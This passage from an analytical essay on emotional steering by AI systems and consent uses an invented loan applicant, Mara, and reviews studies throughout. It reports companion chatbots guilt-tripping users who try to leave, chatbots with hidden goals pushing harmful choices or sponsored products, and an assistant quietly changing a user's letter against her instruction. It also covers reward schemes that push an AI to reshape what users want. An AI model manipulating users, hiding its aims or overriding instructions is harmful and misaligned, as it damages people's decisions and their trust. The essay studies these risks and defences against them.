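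An adult in China therefore has some protection whether or not they agreed to the steering or made a bad decision because of it. But the Chinese government has the final say on when an adult depends too much on a chatbot. The same draft required providers to train their systems on data consistent with "core socialist values". A state could use its power to protect people from emotional manipulation to tell companies which feelings to encourage.

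## Does knowing about the influence protect people from it?

Suppose that before an app plays any music, it shows Mara a notice explaining that the lender wants her calm before she signs and that the app will pick songs according to her pulse. If manipulation is hidden influence, a notice this full should prevent it. On other views of manipulation, the notice helps less. Nagging still wears people down when they know it is nagging. If the music removes a fear that fits the loan, the fear is gone whether or not Mara knew what the music was for. And a company that doesn't care whether she sees reasons can admit this in writing without changing what it does.

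People also expect different things from disclosure. It might let Mara refuse, because she learns about the music in time to switch it off. It might weaken the effect, so that the music calms her less or has less influence on what she signs. Or it might make the influence more respectful, because the lender has dealt with her openly. Disclosure can achieve some of these without the others. For example, a dentist who warns that an injection will sting lets the patient refuse and treats them with respect, but the warning doesn't make the injection sting any less.

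### Goodbyes that people can see through

Companion chatbots are a useful test because some of their tactics are blatant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what the chatbots do when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three collections of real chats. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

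They then audited six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulating the user.

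The manipulative replies used six tactics, sometimes in combination. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), or described physically holding the user back (13%). A few ignored the goodbye. The audit doesn't show whether designers wrote these tactics into the apps or the models learned them in training.

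To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and a prominent button for ending the conversation appeared. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the average results. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people only read a short exchange and rated how likely they were to quit the app.

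| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after every tactic, but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent a quick retort. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of these effects. The guilt result is mildly reassuring for Mara, whose app tries to make people feel guilty, but people may feel little guilt toward a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. In another experiment, with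 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

Many participants could see what Jessie was doing but still responded to it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. One wrote, "Sorry that's a little creepy." Yet 43% answered politely, some even after Jessie had grabbed their arm.

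The figures slightly overstate the tactics' power. A neutral goodbye needs no answer, so someone who types "I really have to go" counts as more engaged than someone who just leaves. Staying 42 seconds instead of 16 may be mostly politeness. The minute and a half that people stayed after the hint is harder to explain as politeness.

Noticing the manipulation may matter more later. People who read the exchanges rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, and the more manipulative they found a reply, the more they wanted to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. But these were only intentions, and the app was fictional. The hint, which held people longest, also did not make readers want to quit any more than the neutral reply did.

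### How often people notice

In other settings, most people don't seem to notice the influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people take advice from a chatbot on hypothetical decisions. Some made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

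The researchers randomly assigned people to a neutral adviser, an adviser with secret instructions to push one harmful option, or an adviser with the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. In the financial decisions, people with either manipulative adviser switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the neutral adviser, 28.3% and 35.8%, and the gap is large with either figure. In the emotional decisions, the rate was about 42% with the manipulative advisers and 12.8% with the neutral one. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference, so the secret instructions were enough to produce the effect.

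Few participants remarked that their adviser seemed to have a motive of its own. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% did so with the simpler manipulative adviser and 28.9% with the one that had the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, not reliably different from the 2.5% who suspected the neutral adviser. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about this directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so.

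Judging by the financial results, suspicion may not have protected people much. About twice as many people voiced suspicion when the adviser had the tactics, yet people moved to harmful options about as often with the tactics as without them. This is weak evidence, though, because the tactics could have made the advice both more persuasive and more suspicious.

People also miss promotion when they make a real purchase. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. Among people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, close to the rate expected by chance. Among people who used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% reported any bias.

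When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its aim, the share of people who reported bias fell to 14.6%, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%. This is a problem for the view that manipulation gets its power from concealment, because the chatbot persuaded more people when it wasn't told to hide its aim, and most people still didn't notice the bias.

### What a notice has to say

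If people rarely notice influence on their own, telling them about it might help. Disclosure laws such as California's mostly require chatbots to say that they are machines, and the EU's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a label protects people. In the study, 1,500 UK adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. The researchers measured participants' support for the policy before and after the discussion on a scale from 0 to 100.

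Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

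This fits Susser and colleagues' claim that people need to understand who is influencing them, how and why. Even a perfect notice might not have reduced the shift to zero. The chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, so some of the remaining 6.3 points may come from people accepting good arguments, which they had no reason to resist.

Other notices that mention a purpose have had less effect. Salvi and colleagues warned some readers that the chatbot would promote certain books, and put a "Sponsored" label on each one. Of these readers, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps readers didn't much mind the promotion, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random. Those books were on average as good as the rest, so someone who liked the sound of one had little reason to reject it just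 because a publisher might be paying.

The strongest protection so far comes from DISARM, an interface that comments on a conversation in real time. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. For 238 participants, DISARM showed a warning after the chatbot's third reply and from then on marked each manipulative message with a small tag. They could click the tag to see the manipulative words, the name of the tactic and the goal it might serve. The other 250 used the same chatbot without the interface.

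People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was pushing, on a 0-to-100 scale. People with it moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. They also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and well-intentioned. DISARM had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow the chatbot's advice. Across whole conversations, including the first few messages before the warning appeared, people with DISARM showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in 20.

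DISARM took its tags from the chatbot's own plan, which named the tactic before each reply, an advantage a real product would lack. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two human judges agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. The study never put false tags on honest advice, so it can't show whether people judged the advice better or just distrusted whatever the interface marked. It also lasted only one session, and repeated warnings may become less effective.

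DISARM also told people that the advice served a harmful goal, which is an ordinary reason to discount advice. But knowing that a song is meant to calm her gives Mara no particular reason to feel less calm, though it does give her a reason not to treat the calm as a sign that the loan is fine. A good notice might therefore protect her decision about the loan even if she felt just as calm, but none of these experiments steered people's moods and then tested whether a notice protected their decisions.

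### Influences that work when announced

Research on nudges gives some idea of what happens when people know about an influence that doesn't work by argument. According to *Nudgeability*, many writers have thought nudges work only "in the dark", partly because nudges are supposed to act on automatic processes and partly because people resent being pushed.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with several hundred people who filled in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life care. The form came with answers already ticked, either for prolonging life or for comfort. On specific treatments, such as feeding tubes, 46.9% chose comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% when prolonging life was, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among people who had learned about the defaults beforehand, the gap was about 10 points. Others learned about the defaults afterwards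 and then filled in a second form with nothing ticked, and the gap was still 11 points.

The defaults therefore still had some effect, though a weaker one. They can't have worked as recommendations, because the researchers had explained that other people were getting the opposite default. Later research also suggests that nudges can work after they are disclosed. *Defaults at Work* cites several studies in which disclosing a nudge, or even its goal, didn't significantly weaken it. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that voluntarily disclosing a default made people more likely to go along with it, perhaps because they appreciated the honesty.

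Loewenstein and colleagues treat their result as good news, since defaults that still work after being disclosed don't seem to depend on deceit. I think they're right, and also that the result should discourage anyone who hoped that knowing about an influence would be enough to protect people from it.

Placebos are a closer comparison with Mara's music than defaults are, because defaults don't work mainly by changing how people feel. In an open placebo trial, researchers give people a pill or spray and tell them it contains no active drug. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 such trials with 4,648 participants. Some of the trials dealt with sadness, guilt or distress that the researchers had induced. Overall, people given placebos did better than control groups by 0.35 standard deviations, a small effect.

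The benefit appeared in what people reported about themselves (0.39) but not clearly in objective measurements (0.09). This weakens the evidence because participants knew whether they had received the placebo and may have reported feeling better out of hope or politeness. Such results can also be hard to interpret without an untreated group. In Schienle and Kogler's *Reducing Emotional Distress with Open-Label Placebos* (2024), 183 people looked at upsetting pictures after taking an open placebo, imagining one, or learning to think about the pictures differently. All the groups reported similar feelings, but with no untreated group for comparison, we can't tell whether all the methods helped or none did.

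In most of the trials that Fendel and colleagues combined, researchers told people not only that they were getting a placebo but also that placebo effects are powerful and that the body responds automatically. The effect was 0.38 in trials with this encouragement and 0.11 in the few without it. The 0.11 could be chance, and so could the difference between the two. But if the difference is real, telling people how an influence works can help it work. Music might calm Mara more if it came with a notice that read "slow music calms most people within minutes" than if it played alone.

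Open placebos suggest that therapists could be honest about the role of hope and still keep some of its benefit. Fendel and colleagues left out comparisons with deceptive placebos, so their results don't show how much would be lost.

### Knowing in time to refuse

There is fairly good evidence that disclosure can weaken an influence on beliefs or advice, provided the notice explains what the system is trying to do. The evidence for moods is much thinner, and the placebo trials suggest that announced influences can still work. Disclosure might also help people refuse, since Mara can't turn down music she doesn't know is aimed at her, but the experiments provide surprisingly little evidence on this. Smith and colleagues required everyone to send at least seven messages, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of conversation, so neither study could count the people who would have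 read the warning and left.

Salvi and colleagues came closer to testing this. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. Where the chatbot had actively promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. Most of those who had kept their book still chose it over the dollar. They may have liked the book, or the influence may already have changed what they wanted.

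In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) compared open and quiet interference in an experiment with 360 people. When an assistant openly resisted an instruction, people could see the interference. Fewer of them completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. When the assistant quietly wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75% sent that letter. Many of them may have come to prefer a suspension, but 11 still said they wanted to cancel.

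A notice therefore helps Mara most if it comes before the music starts, says what the music is for, and has an "off" button beside it. If she got the same notice by email the next morning, she could complain, but she would already have signed.

### Is open influence respectful?

Experiments can show how people react when they learn about an influence, but not whether the influence respects them. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* reports that shoppers found a pre-filled grocery cart much more acceptable when they were told about it. By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants who had read the chatbot's instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

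Disclosure let both groups judge the influence, but it made the influence look better only to the shoppers. The difference probably lies in what each group learned. The shoppers learned about a default that would make climate-friendly shopping easier, while the others learned that a campaign had told its chatbot to hide what it was doing.

Openness can therefore be necessary for respect without being sufficient. The guilt-tripping father in Barnhill's example hides almost nothing. If Mara's app told her that it was about to make her feel guilty, she would be better informed, but she could still reasonably ask why it was doing that to her at all.

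Relying on warnings also leaves it to the recipient to resist the influence. Smith and colleagues argue that when a user objects or asks for balance, the system should change, for instance by dropping its hidden goal. By that standard, a lender that warned Mara before every soothing song and still played the next one after she objected would have been honest but would not have taken her objection seriously.

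## Can consent last when steering changes the person who gave it?

After a few months of soothing songs, Mara may stop objecting to them. Perhaps she has learned that the app helps her. But the app may also have changed what she cares about, in which case her approval comes partly from the steering, much as a drinker's desire for a fourth glass comes partly from the first three.

Affective self-alienation is the extreme case. Once soothing has stopped Mara from looking at interest rates, she won't think of them when someone asks whether the app is good for her.

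A change in the person doesn't by itself cancel their consent. Students agree to an education that will alter their tastes, and few people think their consent expires once it does. It is harder to know whose approval counts when the person's earlier and later selves disagree, or when they agree only because of the influence.

### Four tests of approval

Ordinary consent relies on approval beforehand. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how this can go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If the assistant followed only his original wish, it would keep him writing poems for years after he came to hate it.

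People often judge an experience better once they have had it, which is a reason to address this problem by asking for their approval afterwards. But relying on that approval also rewards a system for changing people so that they approve. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if his assistant shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more.

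Requiring approval both before and after the steering would protect Derek and Bob. It would not protect the person in Pettigrew's example whose family punished them for ever wanting anything, because they might sincerely approve, both before and after, of an app that made them still more deferential. The test can also be too strict, since someone attached to an unhealthy way of thinking may object to a therapist who challenges it and be grateful a year later.

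The remaining test is what the person would have thought without the influence. For Mara, it is whether she would approve of the app in December if she had never used it. This test correctly flags Bob's assistant, but it gives the wrong answer about a depressed man whose treatment restores his hope. Without treatment, he would still believe that nothing could help him, and might reject it. The test is also hard to apply, because nobody can interview a version of Mara who never used the app.

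Requiring approval at both times is probably the best default of the four for a calming app. Its mistakes are mostly failures to act. Mara loses little if an app leaves her alone, but a patient with severe depression could lose a great deal if left without help.

### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about people who adjust to hardship. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster objects to how the fox's preference forms. The fox comes to want the grapes less without choosing to or noticing, because wanting something out of reach is unpleasant. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

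By this standard, Mara's new calm resembles the Stoic's if she set out to care less about money and chose the app for that purpose. It resembles the fox's if she only wanted to sleep and the app gradually made her indifferent to her debts.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), puts more weight on how the preferences affect people's lives. Khader is concerned with preferences that are bad for a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. Khader also warns against assuming that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. For example, a woman who eats last so that her sons can eat more may be making a shrewd bargain in a household where she has little power.

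Khader's approach suggests improving Mara's conditions and seeing whether her preference survives. If she had a month without the app and some help with her bills, would she still want it? But this approach needs an account of what flourishing requires, and people disagree about that far more than about whether an option is within someone's reach.

### When earlier and later valuations disagree

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically. Engineers usually train an AI system with a single reward function, a rule that scores the results of its actions. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" a person could be in. A cognitive state includes the person's beliefs, preferences and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. If no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come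 to have, the situation is "normatively ambiguous".

Here is an invented example. An app could leave Mara's worry about bills alone, soothe her whenever she opens one, or explain the bills. At first, she values these at 6, 2 and 7 points a month. After one month of soothing, her valuations change to 1, 9 and 3. The other two policies don't change her. Over a year, the totals are:

| | Leave her alone | Soothe her | Explain the bills |
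|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scored by her earlier valuations | 72 | 24 | 84 |
| Scored by her later valuations | 12 | 108 | 36 |
| Each month scored as she values it then | 72 | 101 | 84 |

Mara would prefer explaining to soothing if asked beforehand, but soothing to explaining if asked afterwards. Without the app, she would have kept her earlier valuations, so the test of the uninfluenced person also favours explaining.

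The bottom row favours soothing, even though it seems a fair compromise because it respects how she feels at each moment. Soothing scores 2 points in the first month and 9 in each of the other eleven, so the app gains by changing her early. Explaining would win if the app planned for three months or less (21 points to 20 over three months), but soothing wins from the fourth month. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a system that maximises reward scored this way will have an incentive to influence the person if it plans far enough ahead. Shorter plans aren't always safer, though, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

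Carroll and colleagues also propose a version of approval at both times that allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every valuation the person could reach. Soothing fails because it scores 24 under a valuation where doing nothing scores 72. Explaining passes because it scores higher than doing nothing under both valuations, 84 to 72 and 36 to 12. When a person's possible valuations conflict more sharply, doing nothing may be the only policy allowed.

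We can't tell from the numbers who is right. Suppose Mara's old worry was a phobia that made her leave bills unopened until the bailiffs came. The same table would then describe a successful treatment, and most people would side with her later valuations. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the correct standard from the mathematics alone.

Developers have often picked a standard without discussing it. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished replies, resembles asking for approval afterwards. This training can therefore reward flattery, or anything else that makes people like a reply by the time they rate it.

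### A patient with two answers

Doctors in the Netherlands faced a real version of this problem, which Leentjens and co-authors described in 2004. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease had deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain. The stimulation made him manic, and his doctors couldn't control the mania. They judged him mentally incompetent while the stimulator was on, so they had to decide whether to turn it off before asking him what he wanted.

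If the patient had been asked with the stimulator on, the stimulation would have impaired the judgment behind the answer. With it off, the Parkinson's symptoms would have been untreated, and the patient might have agreed to almost anything for relief. Asking with the stimulator off still seems better, because suffering gives a person a reason to want treatment, whereas mania makes it harder to weigh reasons.

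Philosophers have disagreed about what the case shows. According to Richter's *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026), Felicitas Kraemer thinks the patient's decisions had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, roughly whether he felt like himself, while Walter Glannon discusses the case in terms of autonomy. Richter finds such interpretations somewhat speculative and objects that Kraemer's rests on one patient's testimony. Still, a person can feel most like himself when he is least able to decide, so doctors can't settle the matter by asking which state feels right.

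### Closed-loop stimulation for depression

Most deep brain stimulation runs continuously at settings a doctor has chosen, but closed-loop systems for depression respond to the patient's brain activity. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers first use temporary electrodes to find a signal that tracks the patient's symptoms and a site where stimulation relieves them. They then implant a device that stimulates only when the signal appears. BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes one patient whose device stimulated in six-second bursts. The patient said "my lens of the world changed" and credited the device with a return to "my best self".

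That approval came after treatment, and the change in outlook that treatment caused helped produce it. It would be unreasonable to dismiss the approval for that reason, because severe depression also distorts judgment, so a patient's untreated judgment isn't necessarily more reliable. Switching off the stimulator made the Dutch patient more competent to decide, but it may make a depressed patient less competent.

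A closed-loop device acts as a low mood begins, and the patient might doubt the device only when her mood is low. Her doctors may therefore never hear that doubt unless they turn the device off for a while.

The latest result came in November 2026 from Zhejiang University in China, whose DeepAxtiv system chooses a stimulation site for each patient and adjusts the settings based on brain signals. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients with treatment-resistant depression responded and five reached remission, with effects appearing in one to eight weeks. The study had no control group, and the team hasn't published a paper. The team reported that one patient's symptoms changed markedly when stimulation stopped and eased when it resumed. Inside BCI calls this the strongest evidence so far, but the article reports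 no blinding.

Controls matter because earlier results without them looked better. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, by Krystal, Chang and colleagues, summarises the two largest trials that compared continuous stimulation with a sham. In one, 20% of patients responded to real stimulation and 14% to the sham, and in the other, 20% and 17%. Neither difference was statistically significant. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* describes the design of a later trial in Shanghai, which gave 26 patients two weeks each of real and sham stimulation in random order. Their depression improved more with the real stimulation.

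The UCSF trial should provide a better test of the closed loop itself. According to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, the trial's last stage will compare closed-loop stimulation with bursts on a fixed schedule, without patients knowing which they are getting. But that comparison may not happen soon, because the trial's registry entry, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*, lists it as still recruiting.

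### Do chatbots change what people want?

Far more people use chatbots than implants, and some trials have measured whether regular chatbot use makes people lonelier or more dependent. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of the person's own choice.

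With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. The engaging voice lowered dependence by only 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it didn't create the attachment one might have feared. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent.

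In the study's most worrying result, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But this is only a correlation. People chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but no group went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

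Even the comparisons between voice and text aren't purely randomised, because Fang and colleagues held usage time constant. Voice users talked for longer, about six minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with just over four with text, so this adjustment removed part of the voice's effect.

A larger trial bears more directly on consent. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

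At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. People who talked to the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. By the end, their intention to seek AI companionship was also about 6 points higher. Their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues distinguish "liking" from "wanting", and estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

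This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people want from chatbots, although the changes were modest. It also makes approval given afterwards harder to interpret, because a user can want to continue without thinking the conversations are any good. A company that counted renewed subscriptions as approval would be measuring users' desire to continue.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study did not assign users to continue or stop, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. About a quarter of those had given up chatbots, so dependence is not inevitable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026)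 describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Breaks, renewals, limits and an outsider

A break from the system is the closest anyone can get to consulting the uninfluenced person. Mara could go a month without the app, look at her bills, and then decide whether to go back. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness about conversations ending rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so a decision on the first day of a break may reflect the loss more than a considered view. Breaks also can't undo lasting changes, and they may be dangerous for a patient with an implant.

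Renewed consent is easier to arrange, and it works well for people like Derek, who come to hate what they agreed to, but it does much less for people like Bob. Carroll and colleagues describe this problem with retraining a system on a person's latest preferences, since someone the system has already changed may ask for more of the same. An app that asks Mara every month whether she is happy will detect steering she dislikes, but not steering that has changed her judgment.

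Limits agreed in advance don't depend on her later mood, but like a Ulysses contract, they can bind her to a mistake. It is therefore safer to limit the system's methods and running time than to set a goal for her feelings. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) similarly proposes that chatbots adapt to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. Such limits could forbid guilt trips even for a user who responded well to them. They would be less useful against slow music, because it is harmless on most nights.

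The remaining option is to give an independent person the power to stop the system. The system hasn't steered this person's judgment, and they may notice that Mara no longer opens her post. But outsiders have their own ideas about how she should live, and giving them power over someone's mind is risky. Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, warned that the law in England and Wales could permit deep brain stimulation for a psychiatric disorder without the patient's consent, and lacked specific safeguards for the treatment.

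For an app, the outsider should be able to pause the steering but not start it or choose its target. Mara could give her sister this power in January, along with a note of what she wouldn't want to lose. If her sister paused the app in December while Mara insisted she was happy, her sister might well be wrong. But Mara would lose only a month of music, and could then switch the app back on if she still wanted it.

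## Does it matter who sets the target?

Mara's sister can pause the music, but she can't decide how Mara should feel. Someone or something else has to, because a closed loop needs a target state. Mara, a clinician, the company behind the app, or a model that plans on Mara's behalf could set the target. A training process could also set it by keeping whichever setting scores best on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for success such as approval or time spent in the app.

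### Five ways to arrive at calm

Five versions of the night before Mara's deadline differ only in who sets the app's target. In all five, the app plays the same slow songs and her pulse falls by the same amount.

| What chose calm | Who can explain it | Who can change it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, with a slider | Mara, who wants to sleep | Mara, at once | Mara for the choice, the developer for whether the slider works |
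| Her therapist, in a treatment plan | The therapist, by pointing to the goal they agreed | The two of them, probably at the next session | The therapist, to a professional body or a court |
| The lender, because calm borrowers sign more often | A manager, who may prefer not to | The lender | The lender, if anyone can prove what it did |
| A language model that read her messages and predicted she would want calm | The model can produce an explanation, which may not be the real one | The developer, or Mara if the app lets her overrule it | The developer, since nobody can sue a model |
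| Software that tried many targets and kept the one with the most thumbs-ups | Perhaps nobody | The developer, by changing the reward and training again | The developer, who can say that nobody there ever chose calm |

All five evenings may end equally well if the loan is sound, or badly if it is a trap. Even the first could end badly, because Mara can choose calm for herself on the one night when she ought to worry. Her therapist could make the same mistake by setting the target weeks before anyone mentioned a loan.

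The five versions differ more in how someone would correct the mistake. Mara can move the slider as soon as she reaches the clause about the second year. The therapist has a duty to reconsider after hearing about the loan. The lender may not think there is a mistake. If software found the target by trial and error, someone would first have to notice what that target was. MindMelody and most of EIBench's scenarios rely on a planning model, so their developers would be accountable for targets they may never have reviewed individually.

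Real systems mix these sources. A company decides which settings a slider offers, and if the lender's app offered only "calm" and "very calm", Mara would set the target herself but have little choice. Stahl and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's comparison of technology to a theatre director, who sets the stage and so determines what can happen in the play.

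### Do only means and effects matter?

Someone might say that it makes no moral difference who sets the target. Mara hears the same songs and feels the same afterwards in every version, just as a fridge set to 4 degrees keeps milk equally cold whoever turned the dial. If the lender's version seems worse, perhaps that is because we imagine that the lender also hid something, pressured her or sold her a bad loan. Those are objections to the lender's methods and their effects, not to who set the target. People also often let others set targets for their feelings. A film director decides when the audience should be frightened, and a dentist picks soothing music for the waiting room.

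This is a good argument about a single evening, but most of the difference appears over time. Suppose the songs work too well and Mara falls asleep without signing. The app has met her goal but not the lender's, so the lender has a reason to aim for slightly less calm next time. Knowing who set a target helps to predict what a system will do when circumstances change, so even someone who cares only about effects should want to know.

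The opposing argument is that it matters in itself who sets the target, because a person steered toward someone else's target becomes an instrument. Stahl and colleagues, like Renzo, appeal to Kant's principle against treating people merely as means. In the lender's version, Mara's calm is a step in a sales process. Renzo's objection to imposed ends would also apply, even if the lender believed the loan was good for her.

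This seems right about the lender, but it can't be true of every target that someone else sets. A singing teacher may tell a nervous pupil to aim for excitement instead of calm, and charge for the lesson. The pupil isn't an instrument, because she hired the teacher for this and can ignore the advice. The lender would keep its target even after learning that it was bad for Mara, and she can't change it. So who first picked the target probably matters less than who can overrule it and whether the person who picked it would give it up for the sake of the person being steered.

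### Selling at "prime vulnerability moments"

Stahl and colleagues describe a marketing study that shows how a seller might use information about feelings. In 2013, PHD Media looked for "prime vulnerability moments" and found that American women felt least attractive on Mondays, which might make them more open to buying beauty products. PHD Media spoke of encouraging and empowering women, but one critic suggested it might be the "grossest advertising strategy of all time".

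A Monday advertisement isn't emotional steering, because it relies on the calendar rather than an estimate of how a particular woman feels, and it needn't aim to change her feelings. Stahl and colleagues point out that companies could use real-time data to find such moments much more precisely. They also acknowledge that the customer may benefit, for example if a tired person sees a product that helps with tiredness.

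A seller that sells more when customers feel unattractive has little commercial reason to relieve the feeling and some reason to prolong it. If Mara's lender discovered that slightly anxious borrowers sign fastest, it could make that mood the target, and the same app would pick songs to keep her slightly anxious.

### Can a forecast replace a choice?

A planning model may have no financial interest in Mara's loan, though its developer might, and it may have detailed information about her habits. If it correctly predicts that she would choose to feel calm, asking her may seem unnecessary.

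As with expected agreement, a forecast of what someone would choose is easiest to defend when nobody can ask them, and the app can easily ask Mara. Even a perfect forecast can't replace her choice, just as a man who can predict his wife's vote isn't allowed to fill in her ballot. Asking Mara whether she wants to be calm might also remind her that she hasn't finished reading the contract, which could change her answer.

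Forecasts are more useful for small decisions within a target Mara has already chosen, such as which of two slow songs to play. An app can also use them to make suggestions. If it predicts that she would like to be calm, it could offer her slow music or a look at the loan terms, and let her choose.

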